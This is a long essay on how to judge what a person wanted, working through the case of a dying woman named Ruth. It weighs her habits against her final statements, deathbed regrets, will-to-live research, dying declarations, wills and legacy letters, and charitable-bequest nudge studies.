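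David Enoch raised a more basic doubt in 2005. He asked why, if a person's own desires make things good for her, we should look past the desires she actually has. People put fresh batteries in a watch so that it tracks the correct time. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, any reading would be right and nobody would need to improve the watch. Sobel replies that information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object. Ice-cream tasters clean their palates between flavours to learn what each is like, without anyone having to decide in advance which flavour they ought to prefer. Similarly, a woman who wants a marriage only because she misimagines it does not quite want that marriage. Despite his own objections to informed-desire accounts, Sobel considers them the most plausible available.

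His reply suggests a modest standard that a surrogate could use. Ruth's son needs to know only what she would say about a few days on a ventilator if she had an accurate idea of what they would be like and what might follow, not what she would say after living every possible life. The objections are much weaker against this small correction, though they grow stronger with every further change he imagines in her.

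### The argument for final statements

The case for trusting final statements over habits has four premises:

1. Considered preferences are the ones that others should honour.
2. Everyday behaviour is a distorted sign of those preferences.
3. People make final statements with reflection, long experience and little to gain.
4. Final statements are sincere, informed and stable.

The conclusion is that final statements are better evidence than everyday behaviour of what a person wanted.

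Honouring considered preferences would be a mistake if people's actual wishes have authority however little thought went into them. Ruth's doctors, for example, could not override an unwise choice she made with capacity by appealing to a wiser version of her. It would also be a mistake where malice survives reflection, since a man may disinherit his daughter out of spite after years of calm thought. Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the preferences that create a moral reason to help, even when full information would not remove them. Philosophers also disagree about how reasoning can correct a desire someone has for its own sake. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, rejects the account he gave thirty years earlier and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

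Behaviour would be a reliable sign of what people want if they mostly endorsed their habits once they had the facts and time to think. Researchers could test this by giving weekend workers a clear picture of their finances, letting them reflect for a month and then offering to rearrange their hours for them. If nearly all declined, their habits would look much less like inertia or delay. Even if behaviour is distorted, the case for trusting final statements also has to show that they are better evidence. A bathroom scale that always reads a kilo too heavy is still better evidence of someone's weight than a friend's guess.

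Some of Ruth's statements only partly fit the picture of a person who speaks from reflection and experience, with nothing to gain. She was calm when she refused ventilation, but she had no relevant experience. She knew the house well when she asked her son to keep it, but she was ill in hospital and may not have thought about the hospice's share. Dying people can also have a good deal to gain, such as a son's gratitude, a brother's forgiveness or a reputation for generosity. The premise would be false if most final statements were signed in a hurry or made under pressure at the bedside.

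Even years of reflection do not guarantee that a statement is sincere, informed and stable. If Ruth told her son to keep the house and told a nurse that he should sell it, she probably said at least one of those things to please the listener. If a doctor's explanation would have changed her mind about ventilation, her refusal was uninformed. If she gave different answers a few months apart without learning anything new, her preference was unstable. Researchers have tested advance directives for this kind of instability. But stability alone is a weak reason to trust a statement. If Ruth had believed for ten years that nobody comes off a ventilator, she would have refused one every time she was asked, each time because of the same mistake.

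### Weighing a habit against a statement

Behaviour can be more distorted than a statement and still be the better evidence, as the following model illustrates with invented numbers. The aim is to estimate how many hours a week Ruth would, on reflection, have wanted to work. The hours in her diary each week equal that true figure plus a bias and random noise. The bias is the same every week and might come from putting off an awkward talk with her clients, while the noise varies with tax deadlines and colds. The figure she gives when she talks about her hours also equals the true figure plus a bias, perhaps from a wish to sound like a devoted mother, and noise from her mood that day.

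Nobody knows which way either bias runs, so the model treats each as a random draw that averages zero. Variance, the average squared error, measures how large the biases and the noise are likely to be. The errors in the diary are independent of the errors in what she says. Suppose the diary covers 100 weeks, with a bias variance of 9 and a noise variance of 100 for each week. A statement has a bias variance of 4 and a noise variance of 16. Averaging the weeks divides the noise variance by 100 but leaves the bias as it was:

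- Error variance of the diary average = 9 + 100/100 = 10
- Error variance of one statement = 4 + 16 = 20

The most accurate weighted average weights each source in proportion to 1 divided by its error variance. The diary therefore gets (1/10) ÷ (1/10 + 1/20), or two thirds, and the statement gets one third. If the diary averages 52 hours and Ruth says 43 would have been right, the best estimate is 49. Her statement gets less weight, even though it has the smaller bias, because a single remark is so noisy.

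Now suppose she gives her view on four occasions, far enough apart that her moods are unrelated. The noise variance falls to 16/4 = 4 and the total to 8, so the statements get about 56% of the weight. If they also average 43 hours, the best estimate drops to 47.

| Weeks of diary | Statements | Error variance, diary | Error variance, statements | Weight on diary | Weight on statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
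| 1 | 1 | 109 | 20 | 16% | 84% |
| 10 | 1 | 19 | 20 | 51% | 49% |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 67% | 33% |
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 44% | 56% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 9 | 20 | 69% | 31% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 9 | 4 | 31% | 69% |

More data reduces noise but not bias. The first hundred weeks cut the diary's error variance from 109 to 10, but further weeks could cut it only to 9. Once a family has a long record of a person's habits, they learn more by asking the person several times what she wants than by extending the record for more years. They need to space the questions out, because if Ruth repeats herself four times in one afternoon, the same mood affects all four answers and the error variance stays close to 20.

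The assumption of independent errors can easily fail. If Ruth learned as a child that rest is laziness, that lesson would make her work longer hours and also affect what she said about her work. Her diary and her statements would then agree, and the combined estimate would look more reliable than it was.

The bias figures are also guesses. An observer can estimate noise from how much the weeks or the answers vary, but can't measure how far a lasting bias has moved the average from the true figure, which nobody ever sees. Giving behaviour the larger bias is therefore another normative assumption. If the two bias variances are swapped, the diary gets 83% of the weight against one statement and still gets 72% against four.

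If the question were about ventilation instead of working hours, Ruth's habits would have a very large error variance as evidence of what she wants. Nearly all the weight would then go to her directive, even if she signed it with little idea of what a ventilator does.

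## Deathbed wishes and regrets

In the last week of her life, Ruth asked her son to keep the house. Many people would give her words extra weight because she was dying. The philosopher Neil Levy describes the reasoning in *Thoughts about Final Thoughts*, his introduction to an essay for Aeon magazine. Someone about to die might no longer care about money, status or petty quarrels, and so see more clearly what makes a life worthwhile. If so, Ruth's son could learn more about what she wanted from one remark in her hospital bed than from forty years of her diaries.

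### Ware's list of regrets

The best-known evidence comes from Bronnie Ware, an Australian who looked after patients who had gone home to die. In her own account, AARP's *5 Top Regrets of the Dying*, she lists the regrets she heard most often:

1. They had lived as others expected and lacked the courage to be true to themselves.
2. They had worked too hard.
3. They had not dared to express their feelings.
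4. They had lost touch with their friends.
5. They had not let themselves be happier.

The list spread quickly. Smith (2010) says it reached him through Twitter and calls it "enormously useful information" in *contemplating my deathbed*, a post on the BMJ's website. An academic review, *Existential Suffering in Palliative Care*, repeats the list, and journalists still publish similar ones. *These are the top 3 regrets at the end of life* (Mikhail, 2025) reports the regrets that a death doula (someone who supports dying people and their families) heard at more than 1,000 bedsides.

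Ware cared for her patients during the last three to twelve weeks of their lives, and they voiced these regrets "when questioned" about what they would have done differently. She does not say how many patients there were, how she worded her questions or how many patients had no regrets, so readers cannot work out how common each regret was. She also mixes what patients told her with her own views, such as that many people fell ill because of suppressed bitterness.

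The economist Robin Hanson gives a very different account in *Deathbed Regret Is Far*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. His wife had supported ten dying patients a week for ten years as a hospice social worker, and could not recall any of these 5,000 patients spontaneously expressing a general regret about their life. She usually kept her questions open, for example by inviting patients to talk about their lives. Some apologised to particular people or were sorry that they would never see Europe, and others talked about what they were proud of. The figure of 5,000 assumes ten new patients every week, so the true number may be much lower, and the account is one person's memory, reported by her husband. The two accounts are compatible, since Ware asked about regrets and Hanson's wife did not.

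Ullrich, Hollburg and colleagues (2022) collected more systematic evidence in Hamburg for *What are the personal last wishes of people with a life-limiting illness?*. They put an open-ended written question to patients starting specialist palliative care. Of the 361 who answered, 243 said they had a personal last wish. Of these, 31% wanted to travel, 18% wanted to do some other activity, such as playing the piano again, and 16.5% wanted to recover. Only six people (2.5%) wished they could turn back time, and some of those just wanted to be young again. One patient wanted to go back to work. The question was about wishes, so people with regrets may not have mentioned them.

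Hanson offers two explanations for answers like those on Ware's list. The first is that they are disguised boasts, like telling a job interviewer that your main fault is perfectionism. "I worked too hard" can mean "I sacrificed a lot for you". The second is that people think about distant things, including their lives as a whole, in a more idealistic and sociable way than they think about what to do this afternoon, so they praise friendship and happiness and overlook practical needs like paying the bills. The answers still have some value as evidence under either explanation. Someone who boasts of having sacrificed herself for her family probably thinks that family deserves sacrifice. Considered preferences also require calm reflection, which involves some distance from daily concerns. But a person taking such a distant view can easily leave out the practical reasons for what she did.

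### Hindsight and justified decisions

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Jerks, Zombie Robots, and Other Philosophical Misadventures*, argues that the dying are badly placed to judge those practical reasons. If a forty-year-old tells everyone to follow their dreams and stop worrying about money, people can ask why she hasn't left her own job. Having to live by her advice makes her think about its risks, which a dying grandfather giving the same advice won't face. Schwitzgebel adds that hindsight makes past uncertainty hard to remember. Savings that protected a family against losing its home look unnecessary decades later if the family never lost it.

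Suppose Ruth gave up 10 units of enjoyment to work weekends and build up a reserve for her business. She had a one in four chance of a crisis in which the reserve would spare her a loss of 60 units, so on average the work left her better off by 60/4 − 10 = 5 units. But in three cases out of four there is no crisis, and she looks back on a loss of 10. If a hospice were full of people who had made this same sensible choice, three quarters of them could say that they had worked too hard for nothing. We would learn from their regrets how their luck had turned out, but very little about whether they had chosen well.

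The philosophy paper *When should we regret?* argues that people should not regret a decision that was justified by their values and the information available to them when they made it. By this rule, most of these regrets would be mistakes. One example is Kim, a banker who enjoyed finance for years and at 48 wishes she had become an environmental activist. Kim has good reason to change jobs, but no reason to reproach her younger self, who wanted to study economics and couldn't have known that her values would change. Another example is Joe, who wanted to study music but chose physics to please his parents. His regret is appropriate because he went against what he wanted at the time.

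Many people would think someone cold for not regretting harm they had caused through no fault of their own. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a lorry driver who runs over a child despite driving carefully. He thought something would be wrong with a driver who got over it too easily. *When should we regret?* replies that the driver can be horrified by what happened without wishing that she had driven differently. Even if Williams is right, that doesn't tell Ruth's son what his mother valued, which is what he needs to know. Kim's regret is good evidence of what she wants at 48 but not of what she wanted at 25. The first regret on Ware's list would also be evidence of a patient's earlier wishes if the patient, like Joe, had always wanted another life.

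### Regret and the time people have left

People who are not near death also tend to regret what they left undone more than what they did when they look back over their lives. Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, asked participants about two students who were unhappy with their choice of university, one who had transferred and one who had decided to stay. About three quarters expected the student who transferred to feel more regret at first, but 63% expected the one who stayed to feel more in the long run. In another study, people said whether their greatest regret was something they had done or something they had not done. Answers were almost evenly split for the past week, but 84% chose something they had not done when they considered their whole lives.

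Later evidence is weaker. Yeung and Feldman repeated the experiments in 2022. The entry on *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* in FORRT's catalogue of replications quotes them as finding smaller effects in three studies and no such pattern in the one about people's own lives. The website Silicon Canals describes a 2023 study of 2,600 people that also found a shift over time, but regrets about inaction were not a clear majority of lifetime regrets.

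Four of Ware's five regrets are about things people failed to do. If healthy people list similar regrets whenever they look back over several decades, being near death adds little. Researchers could check by asking dying and healthy people of the same age the same question. Schwitzgebel could find no systematic research on deathbed regrets. The closest study he found was of elderly East Germans, whose greatest regret was having been victims of war.

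Regrets also differ in how much they reveal about what a person wanted. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and not very painful, and he later studied the question with Gilovich and Medvec in *Varieties of regret*. A wistful regret may be closer to a pleasant daydream than to a preference. If Ruth said with a smile that she should have been a dancer, her son would be wrong to conclude that she had disliked bookkeeping.

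The best reply to the sceptics is that dying removes some causes of bad decisions. Ruth no longer needed clients, a good reputation or an excuse for working on Saturdays, so she had less reason to deceive herself about any of them. Ware observed that other people's opinions matter very little to the dying. If Ruth had worked weekends mainly for fear of looking lazy, she might have been able to admit it only once nobody could judge her for it. This reply is strongest for statements the person had reason to avoid making earlier. It is weaker for statements about family, because the dying often depend on relatives for care and company and may be more anxious than ever to please them.

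Losing ambition may also be a change in what a person wants rather than a clearer view of what she wanted all along. According to the psychologist Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory, people with plenty of time left tend to pursue knowledge and new contacts, while people with little time left prefer emotional satisfaction and those they already love. In a 1990 study, she and Barbara Fredrickson asked people whether they would rather spend a free half hour with a close relative, an author whose book they had read or a new acquaintance with similar interests. Older people tended to choose the relative. Younger people did too when they imagined they were about to move across the country alone. In a later study, older people who imagined that a medical advance had given them another twenty years no longer showed this preference.

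These experiments suggest that wanting family above all is a normal response to having little time. That wish may be right for Ruth in her last week, and her son should take it seriously when deciding who should sit with her or where she should die. But it does not mean she would have wanted to put family above all in her forties, when she had decades left and a business to run.

### What dying people write

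Healthy people are also poor at imagining how it feels to die. *Dying is Unexpectedly Positive* (Goranson, 2018), a master's thesis, draws on 2,616 posts from 25 blogs whose writers had died of cancer or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. Goranson compared posts from their last three months with posts by 45 healthy people who imagined that they had terminal cancer and only a few months to live. A program counted emotional words. Negative ones made up 1.70% of the patients' words and 2.25% of the healthy writers' words. The groups did not differ significantly in their use of positive words, but the patients used them more often as death approached.

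In her second study, prisoners' last words before execution were more positive and less negative than those written by people imagining the same situation. *A Focused Review of Language Use Preceding Death by Execution* adds that the prisoners referred more to religion and other people, and that their greater use of social words explained part of the difference.

Goranson's results make it risky to guess how a dying person feels by imagining how one would feel in their place. The results are weaker evidence about dying people in general, because the bloggers were well enough to write and chose to do it in public. *How End-of-Life Blogs Re-Affirm the "Power to be Oneself"* finds that such writers use their blogs to assert their identity, speak with authority about dying and leave a legacy. Their posts may therefore be more cheerful than their private thoughts, and even a cheerful writer can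 be wrong about what matters.

### Changes from one day to the next

A deathbed wish usually comes from a single day, and feelings can change a great deal from day to day. Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100 mm line. The typical change was under 10 mm, even between ratings 30 days apart. But patients' largest changes averaged 33 mm within twelve hours and 68 mm over 30 days. Depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general well-being best predicted the ratings, and their relative importance changed over time.

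The largest changes probably exaggerate how unsettled patients were. According to Psychiatric News, the average stay was 22 days, which allows more than forty ratings. With that many ratings, the largest gap will be several times the usual gap even if a patient marks them only a little carelessly. Chochinov and Tataryn later sorted the patients by their overall pattern. Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, with 107 patients in Portugal and Spain who gave ratings once a day for 30 days.

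| Will to live | Canadian patients | Portuguese and Spanish patients |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily high | 58% | 54% |
| Steadily moderate | 11% | 17% |
| Steadily low | 3% | 4% |
| Falling | 18% | 22% |
| Rising | 10% | 3% |

Most patients were therefore fairly steady over weeks, though many had at least one day when they would have said something quite different. If Ruth had told her son on a breathless night that she wanted it all to end, he would have had good reason to ask again in the morning, and to ask why. Chochinov, Hack and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding the Will to Live in Patients Nearing Death*, studied 189 patients with end-stage cancer and found that hopelessness, feeling like a burden and loss of dignity influenced the will to live more than physical distress did. A patient who says she wants to die because she is a burden may change her mind if her family convinces her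 that she isn't one.

All of these figures come from patients with relatively clear minds. Ullrich and colleagues excluded 481 of the 1,713 people they screened because of cognitive impairment, and Chochinov's 168 patients were only 29% of those admitted. Delirium, the acute confusion Ruth had by Thursday, is very common just before death. A 2013 review of studies by Annmarie Hosie and colleagues found rates of 59% to 88% among palliative care inpatients in that period. Delirium often comes and goes within a day, so a patient who makes sense at noon may be confused by midnight. It can also make people quiet and withdrawn, which relatives may mistake for peace.

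One of Hanson's readers suggested that opiate painkillers cause deathbed regrets, but cited no evidence. Opioids can cause drowsiness and confusion, especially after a dose increase, but severe pain also makes it hard to think, so words spoken without painkillers are not necessarily more reliable. Ruth's son could write down what she said, when she said it, and what drugs she had recently taken, then raise the subject again when she was rested.

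### Regrets, requests, promises and messages of love

Relatives often treat everything a dying person says as an instruction. Ruth could have mentioned the house in several ways, and her son would have learned something different from each.

| What Ruth says | Kind of statement | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| "I should have spent more time in that house." | Regret | How she saw her past that day |
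| "Please keep the house." | Request | What she wanted him to do |
| "Promise me you'll never sell it." | Demand for a promise | How much she wanted to be certain of it |
| "I was so happy there with you." | Message of love | What he meant to her |

A son who hears the last sentence and refuses to sell the house for thirty years may be obeying an instruction she never gave. The regret isn't an instruction either, and it would be odd for him to honour it by spending more time in the house himself. Ullrich and colleagues found a similar range among written last wishes. Some patients wanted help with something achievable, such as getting an electric wheelchair, while others expressed a hope or a fantasy, such as stroking leopards. A nurse who hears the second kind can talk about it with the patient without trying to fulfil it.

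A promise adds less evidence than it seems to. It shows that Ruth cared strongly, but her son's "yes" isn't evidence that she had thought the matter through, because few people argue with someone who is dying. He may have known that keeping the house would make it harder to pay the hospice its share, and said nothing because he didn't want to upset her. She would then have lacked the information most likely to change her mind. Whether the promise binds him is a separate moral question.

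Last words can also seem important because they come at the end, like the last sentence of a novel. Schwitzgebel thinks this is partly right, since a person who finally forgives a betrayal changes how the story of that betrayal ends. But a novelist chooses the last sentence with care, while a dying person's final thought may be about lunch or come from panic at not being able to breathe.

### Dignity therapy

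Harvey Chochinov, the psychiatrist behind the will-to-live studies, developed dignity therapy to help dying people record what they want to pass on, so their families need not rely on what they happen to say. A therapist gives the patient questions in advance and then records a conversation based on them. The questions cover the most important parts of the patient's life, the times they felt most alive, what they are proudest of, what they still want to say to the people they love and what they hope for those people. The therapist has the recording typed up, edits it and reads the document back to the patient, who can correct it. The patient then usually gives it to family or friends.

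Chochinov's team published results for the first 100 patients in 2005. Of these patients, 91% were satisfied with the therapy and 76% said it increased their sense of dignity. A larger trial in 2011 randomly assigned 441 patients to dignity therapy, standard palliative care or another kind of supportive conversation. Measured distress did not differ significantly between the groups, but patients who had dignity therapy were more likely to say that it had helped them and would help their families.

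The finished document has a clear advantage over a bedside remark as evidence of what a person wants, because the patient had time to prepare and could correct mistakes. If Ruth had taken part, she might have explained why she chose the hospice. But the therapy is meant to comfort patients and their families, so its questions encourage pride, gratitude and hope. If the patient agrees, the editing also removes material that could badly hurt a reader. A son should therefore not conclude from the document's warmth that his mother had no complaints.

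### Dying declarations

The law has also relied on the belief that dying people can be trusted. Courts often refuse to let a witness repeat what someone else said outside court, because nobody can cross-examine the original speaker. Common-law courts made an exception for dying declarations, in which a victim who expected to die said how the fatal injury had happened. In the English murder case *R v Woodcock* (1789), the judge reasoned that at the point of death "every motive to falsehood is silenced", and compared the situation to speaking under oath. Many people at the time believed that anyone who lied just before dying would soon answer to God for it.

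That reasoning concerns honesty, and an honest victim can still misidentify an attacker in the dark. A dying person may also lie to get revenge or protect a relative. In England, the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* replaced the old exception with general rules on statements by people who have died or cannot testify. In the United States, the Federal Rules of Evidence keep it for homicide prosecutions and civil cases, but only for statements about the cause or circumstances of what the speaker believed to be their imminent death. Ruth's request about the house would not qualify, even if a court accepted that she was sincere.

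American courts also require that the speaker expected to die. In *Shepard v. United States* (1933), a woman told her nurse that her husband had poisoned her. She died a few weeks later. The Supreme Court held that her words were not a dying declaration, because she still hoped to recover when she spoke. Ruth's son faces a similar uncertainty. On Monday she had pneumonia and a reasonable chance of getting better. If she expected to go home, "keep the house" may have meant only that he shouldn't sell it while she was in hospital.

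## Wills and legacy letters

Ruth's request about the house survives only in her son's memory, but her gift to the hospice is in a will she signed in front of two witnesses three years before she died. A will is unusual evidence of what someone wanted. The law prescribes its form. The testator can keep it secret for life, so she doesn't have to please the people who stand to gain or lose by it, and she can revoke it while she has mental capacity. It also transfers her property, which gives her a reason to take care over it. But a bequest takes effect only once she has no further use for the money, and people make wills for reasons other than generosity.

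### What the formalities do

Lawyers usually give four reasons for requiring a will to be written, signed and witnessed. According to willstrustsestates.info's *The four functions of will formalities*, the legal scholars Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson identified three of them in 1941: evidence, caution and protection. Lon Fuller described the fourth, channelling, in an article on contracts the same year.

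A written will preserves evidence of what a person wanted. Ruth's son may misremember what she said on Monday, but the clause about the hospice reads as it did on the day she signed it. Signing in front of witnesses encourages caution and separates a decision from a casual remark, such as offering someone a piano over dinner. Witnesses also protect the testator by making forgery and coercion harder. English law cancels a gift to a witness or a witness's spouse, and the Law Commission wants to extend this rule to a witness's unmarried partner. Wills also follow a standard pattern, which is known as channelling, so courts and executors can recognise one and know how to read it.

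These rules make it very likely that Ruth signed the will and meant it to take effect. They are weaker evidence of how carefully she thought about its terms, because a client can sign a will she has barely read.

Strict rules also exclude good evidence. In England, a signed letter without witnesses normally fails as a will, however clear it is. The Law Commission recommends letting courts accept any record of a dead person's wishes, including a video or sound recording. A judge would have to be satisfied that the wishes were clear and genuine and had not changed by the time of death. If Ruth had left her son a voicemail giving him the house, a court with this power could consider it. Her spoken request on Monday would still fail, because nobody recorded it.

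### Capacity and pressure

The English test of capacity to make a will comes from *Banks v. Goodfellow*, an 1870 Queen's Bench judgment. John Banks had spent time in an asylum and still believed that evil spirits and a dead man were pursuing him. In 1863 he told an attorney that he wanted to leave his property to his niece, Margaret Goodfellow, who lived with him. At the same meeting he added up the rents from his cottages, which came to about £80 a year, and offered his agent a lease of them for £76. The jury upheld the will, and the judges agreed because his delusions had not influenced his choice of heir.

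Under the test, testators must be able to understand what a will does, how much property they have and who has a claim on them. No disorder of the mind may poison their affections or lead them to make a gift they would not otherwise have made. Understanding other people's claims matters most for reliability, since a preference between two people means little if the testator has forgotten one of them. The judges cited *Harwood v. Baker*, an earlier case about a man who left everything to his second wife on his deathbed. That court warned that a very weak person may be able to think only of whoever is at the bedside. Ruth's request about the house is open to the same doubt, because her son was in the room and nobody from the hospice was.

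The test covers what a testator is able to consider, whether or not she considered it. Ruth could have passed it easily and still chosen the hospice on a whim. The Law Commission would replace it with the test in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, and expects the change to affect the result only in borderline cases. For example, a testator whose illness has altered her feelings and values might fail the 1870 test but pass the newer one. Her will would then be good evidence of what she wanted when she signed it, but poor evidence of what she had wanted before she fell ill.

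A will is also invalid if someone coerced the testator, which lawyers call undue influence. Pressure counts as coercion only if it overpowered the testator without convincing her. If a son pleads for a larger share and persuades his mother, the will stands. Anyone who alleges coercion has to prove it, which is difficult because it usually happens in private and the main witness is dead. The Law Commission therefore recommends letting courts infer undue influence when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. The person defending the will would then have to show that it reflected the testator's own wishes. Until the law changes, a will's survival of a challenge is only modest evidence that nobody coerced the testator.

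### What a bequest costs

Ruth left the hospice money she could no longer spend herself, so her son bears the cost of the gift. Tax can reduce that cost, since UK inheritance tax takes 40% of an estate above £325,000 but exempts gifts to charity. A £10,000 gift to a hospice from the taxable part of an estate leaves the other heirs only £6,000 worse off. A bequest is therefore weaker evidence of generosity than a lifetime gift of the same size.

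The bequest is still evidence of how she ranked the hospice against her son, because before tax every pound left to one is a pound less for the other. A bequest can also be a sensible way to give for someone who doesn't know how long she will live. Suppose Ruth has £90,000 in savings and a one in three chance of needing all of it for a care home. If she gives away £30,000 now, she risks being £30,000 short. If she instead leaves the hospice a third of whatever remains, she is never short. The hospice receives £30,000 if she doesn't need care and nothing if she does, an average of £20,000. A woman who put her own security first, then the hospice, then the last third of her son's inheritance would give nothing for forty years and then leave the same will as Ruth.

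Ruth's pattern may not be rare. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *9 lessons about planned giving that may surprise you* reports that some organisations receive more than 30% of their bequests from people who had never given to them. This figure comes from the fundraising industry, and some of those people may have given to other charities.

### Rewards, threats and equal shares

Parents can also use a will to influence their children. The Queen's Bench saw this as an advantage, quoting an American judge who thought control over property helped an old man to "command the attention due to his infirmities".

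In *The Strategic Bequest Motive* (1985), the economists Douglas Bernheim, Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued that parents use bequests to influence their children. In their model, a parent wants visits and phone calls and lets the children know that their shares depend on keeping in touch. The threat is believable only if the parent could leave the money to someone else, so there must be at least two possible heirs. Using an American survey of older people, they found that children kept in closer touch with parents who had more wealth to leave. This held in families with two or more children but not for only children, and pension wealth, which parents cannot bequeath, had no such effect. In 1998, Maria Perozek found that the link was not robust when she accounted for more facts about the children and their families.

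The theory also has to explain why so many parents treat their children alike. Mark Wilhelm found in 1996 that more than two thirds of the American estates he studied went to the children in exactly equal shares. The division hardly varied with the children's incomes. In *A warm glow in the after life*, Sanders and Smith (2014) interpret this as a sign of strong norms about fairness. Yet studies by Kathleen McGarry and others show that parents give more during their lifetimes to the children who earn less. Defenders of the strategic theory can reply that equal shares don't rule it out, because parents never have to carry out a threat that works.

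This contrast may mean that lifetime gifts show whom parents want to help, while wills follow convention. Bernheim and Sergei Severinov suggested another explanation in 2003. Children all learn what is in the will and could take unequal shares as a sign of unequal love, but they may never see each other's cheques. On this view, parents do want equal division, but more to protect their children's feelings than to meet their needs. Parents writing a will also don't know which child will be poor when they die, whereas they can give money when a child loses a job.

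Equal division is less universal than the early studies implied. Marco Francesconi, Robert Pollak and Domenico Tabasso found that about a third of older American parents with wills planned unequal shares, especially if they had stepchildren or had lost touch with a child. An unconventional will is more likely than a conventional one to reflect a specific decision. Leaving everything to an only son is conventional, so Ruth's gift to the hospice probably had a particular cause, perhaps gratitude, a suggestion from her will-writer or annoyance with her son. If she never told him about the gift, she can't have been using it to get more visits.

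### When a will-writer mentions charity

In 2012 the Behavioural Insights Team, then part of the UK government, tested whether a question could change what people put in their wills. Customers of Co-operative Legal Services made their wills by phone, with a will-writer following a script. The baseline script did not mention charity. Some will-writers then began asking customers whether they would like to leave money to charity. Others said that many customers like to do so and asked, "Are there any causes you're passionate about?"

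The Behavioural Insights Team's *Applying behavioural insights to charitable giving* (2013) reports the main results. Sanders and Smith later analysed 2,670 of the wills, allowing for differences in clients' age, wealth and family, and for differences between will-writers.

| | No question | Plain question | "Many customers" and "passionate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients leaving money to charity, original report | 4.9% | 10.8% | 15.4% |
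| Estimated change, all clients | – | +5 points | +11 points |
| Estimated change, clients without children | – | +16 points | +31 points |
| Estimated change, clients with children | – | +0.4 points | +3 points |

Neither estimate for parents is statistically distinguishable from zero. The comparison with the baseline is also weaker than the headline suggests, because the baseline wills came from earlier months, when the clients were somewhat different, and the team assigned the two questions at random to only nine will-writers. According to the original report, the average gift doubled from £3,300 to £6,661, but Sanders and Smith state that nobody recorded the size of gifts in the baseline period, so they could compare amounts only between the two questions. In the published version, *Can simple prompts increase bequest giving*, Sanders and Smith (2016) estimate that the social and emotional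 wording increased the proportion of wills with a charitable gift by 50%.

The team then ran eight smaller trials with firms of solicitors. The Behavioural Insights Team reported in 2016 that telling clients about other people's giving increased donations by roughly 40% among those making their first will. The New Zealand Law Society's *Lawyers very influential in promoting legacy giving* adds that the same message discouraged giving among people revising an existing will. Asking about charities that had mattered to clients or their families was the only approach that increased donations from clients both with and without children. Messages about the good a gift would do after the client's death consistently did worse than the others.

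The director of Remember A Charity, the campaign that helped to run the first trial, thinks the question uncovered a wish to give that people already had. In the campaign's *Gifts in Wills to charities treble in new “nudge” study*, he argues that many people support leaving a gift to charity but forget it when they make their wills. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, 35% of people say they would happily leave a gift but only 6.3% do. The plain question gave clients no new reason to donate, and it had little effect on parents, who usually had somewhere else they wanted the money to go. Both facts suggest that it worked by reminding people of something they already favoured.

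Forgetfulness can't be the whole explanation, because before the will-writing call every client, including those in the baseline period, received an information pack that mentioned gifts to charity. The wording of the question also mattered, although a firm intention to give should not depend on it. Small changes in wording affect people's stated intentions elsewhere too. In *The Negative Effects of Small Gift References in Charitable Bequest Marketing*, James and Routley (2025) asked 939 Americans how likely they were to include a charity in a new will. The average answer was 48.6% after a sentence about "a gift in a will" and 37.9% when the sentence specified a gift of 10% of the estate.

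Many clients probably had no definite view until somebody asked. Being asked would then have helped shape a partly formed preference, so the test is whether they would stand by their answer. Researchers could find out by contacting the clients a year later, explaining what the gift would cost their relatives and offering to change the will for free. If most kept the gift, it would be reasonable to call it a considered preference, even if someone else first raised the subject.

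### Old wills and missing wills

A will can be out of date without anyone noticing. In England and Wales, marriage automatically revokes an earlier will, and the Law Commission heard that most people don't know this. Someone who remarries at seventy may die believing their will still provides for the children of their first marriage, when most or all of the estate will go to the new spouse. The Law Commission wants to abolish the rule, partly because some people marry vulnerable older people for their money.

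Later events can also prevent a valid will from doing what its maker wanted. Margaret Goodfellow outlived John Banks by two years and died young, unmarried and without a will. His property then passed to her heir, who was not related to Banks by blood, although Banks had other nephews and nieces he was fond of. Nobody seems to have considered this possibility when he signed the will.

Ruth could have changed her will at any time in her last three years, and she didn't. That is some evidence that she still wanted the gift, but leaving a will alone takes no effort. If her son attributes her forty years without a donation to inertia, he should accept that inertia may also explain why she left her will unchanged.

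Many people leave no will. A University of Bristol summary of the charity research uses an estimate that only 37% of people who die in the UK have one. A 2021 Gallup poll found that 46% of US adults had one. When someone dies without a will, intestacy rules decide which relatives inherit. Aubry, Munnell and Wettstein (2024) found that most Americans without a will intend to write one, and that offering them money makes them more likely to do it. Most of these people seem to be putting off a decision, so the lack of a will is very weak evidence of what they wanted and doesn't show that they approved of the intestacy rules.

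### Legacy letters

A will normally disposes of property without giving reasons. The writer can explain them in a legacy letter, which does not itself transfer any property. Jewish families have long written such letters. In the twelfth century the translator Judah ibn Tibbon wrote one to his son Samuel, complaining that Samuel neglected his studies and telling him how to look after the family library.

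A letter has none of the safeguards of a will. Nobody has to witness it or check that the writer had capacity, and relatives have little reason to challenge it in court because no money depends on it. The writer can also praise generosity without giving any money away, whereas Ruth's bequest at least reduced what her son received. A mother writing to her son may also leave out whatever would hurt him. However, she can give him the letter while she is alive, and he can then ask her what she meant.

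Letters are most useful when circumstances change after the will is written. Suppose the hospice had closed before Ruth died. If she had written that its nurses were kind to her sister, her son might conclude that her gratitude was to those nurses and did not extend to another hospice. If she had written that nobody should die alone, a gift to a different hospice would be closer to what she wanted. He could not tell from the will alone which reason she had.

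### Ruth's gift to the hospice

If there is no letter, Ruth's son could ask to see the will-writer's notes. They might record whether Ruth raised charity herself, whether her son was in the room and whether an earlier will also included the hospice. A gift in two wills made years apart would be much better evidence of a settled wish than a gift in only one.

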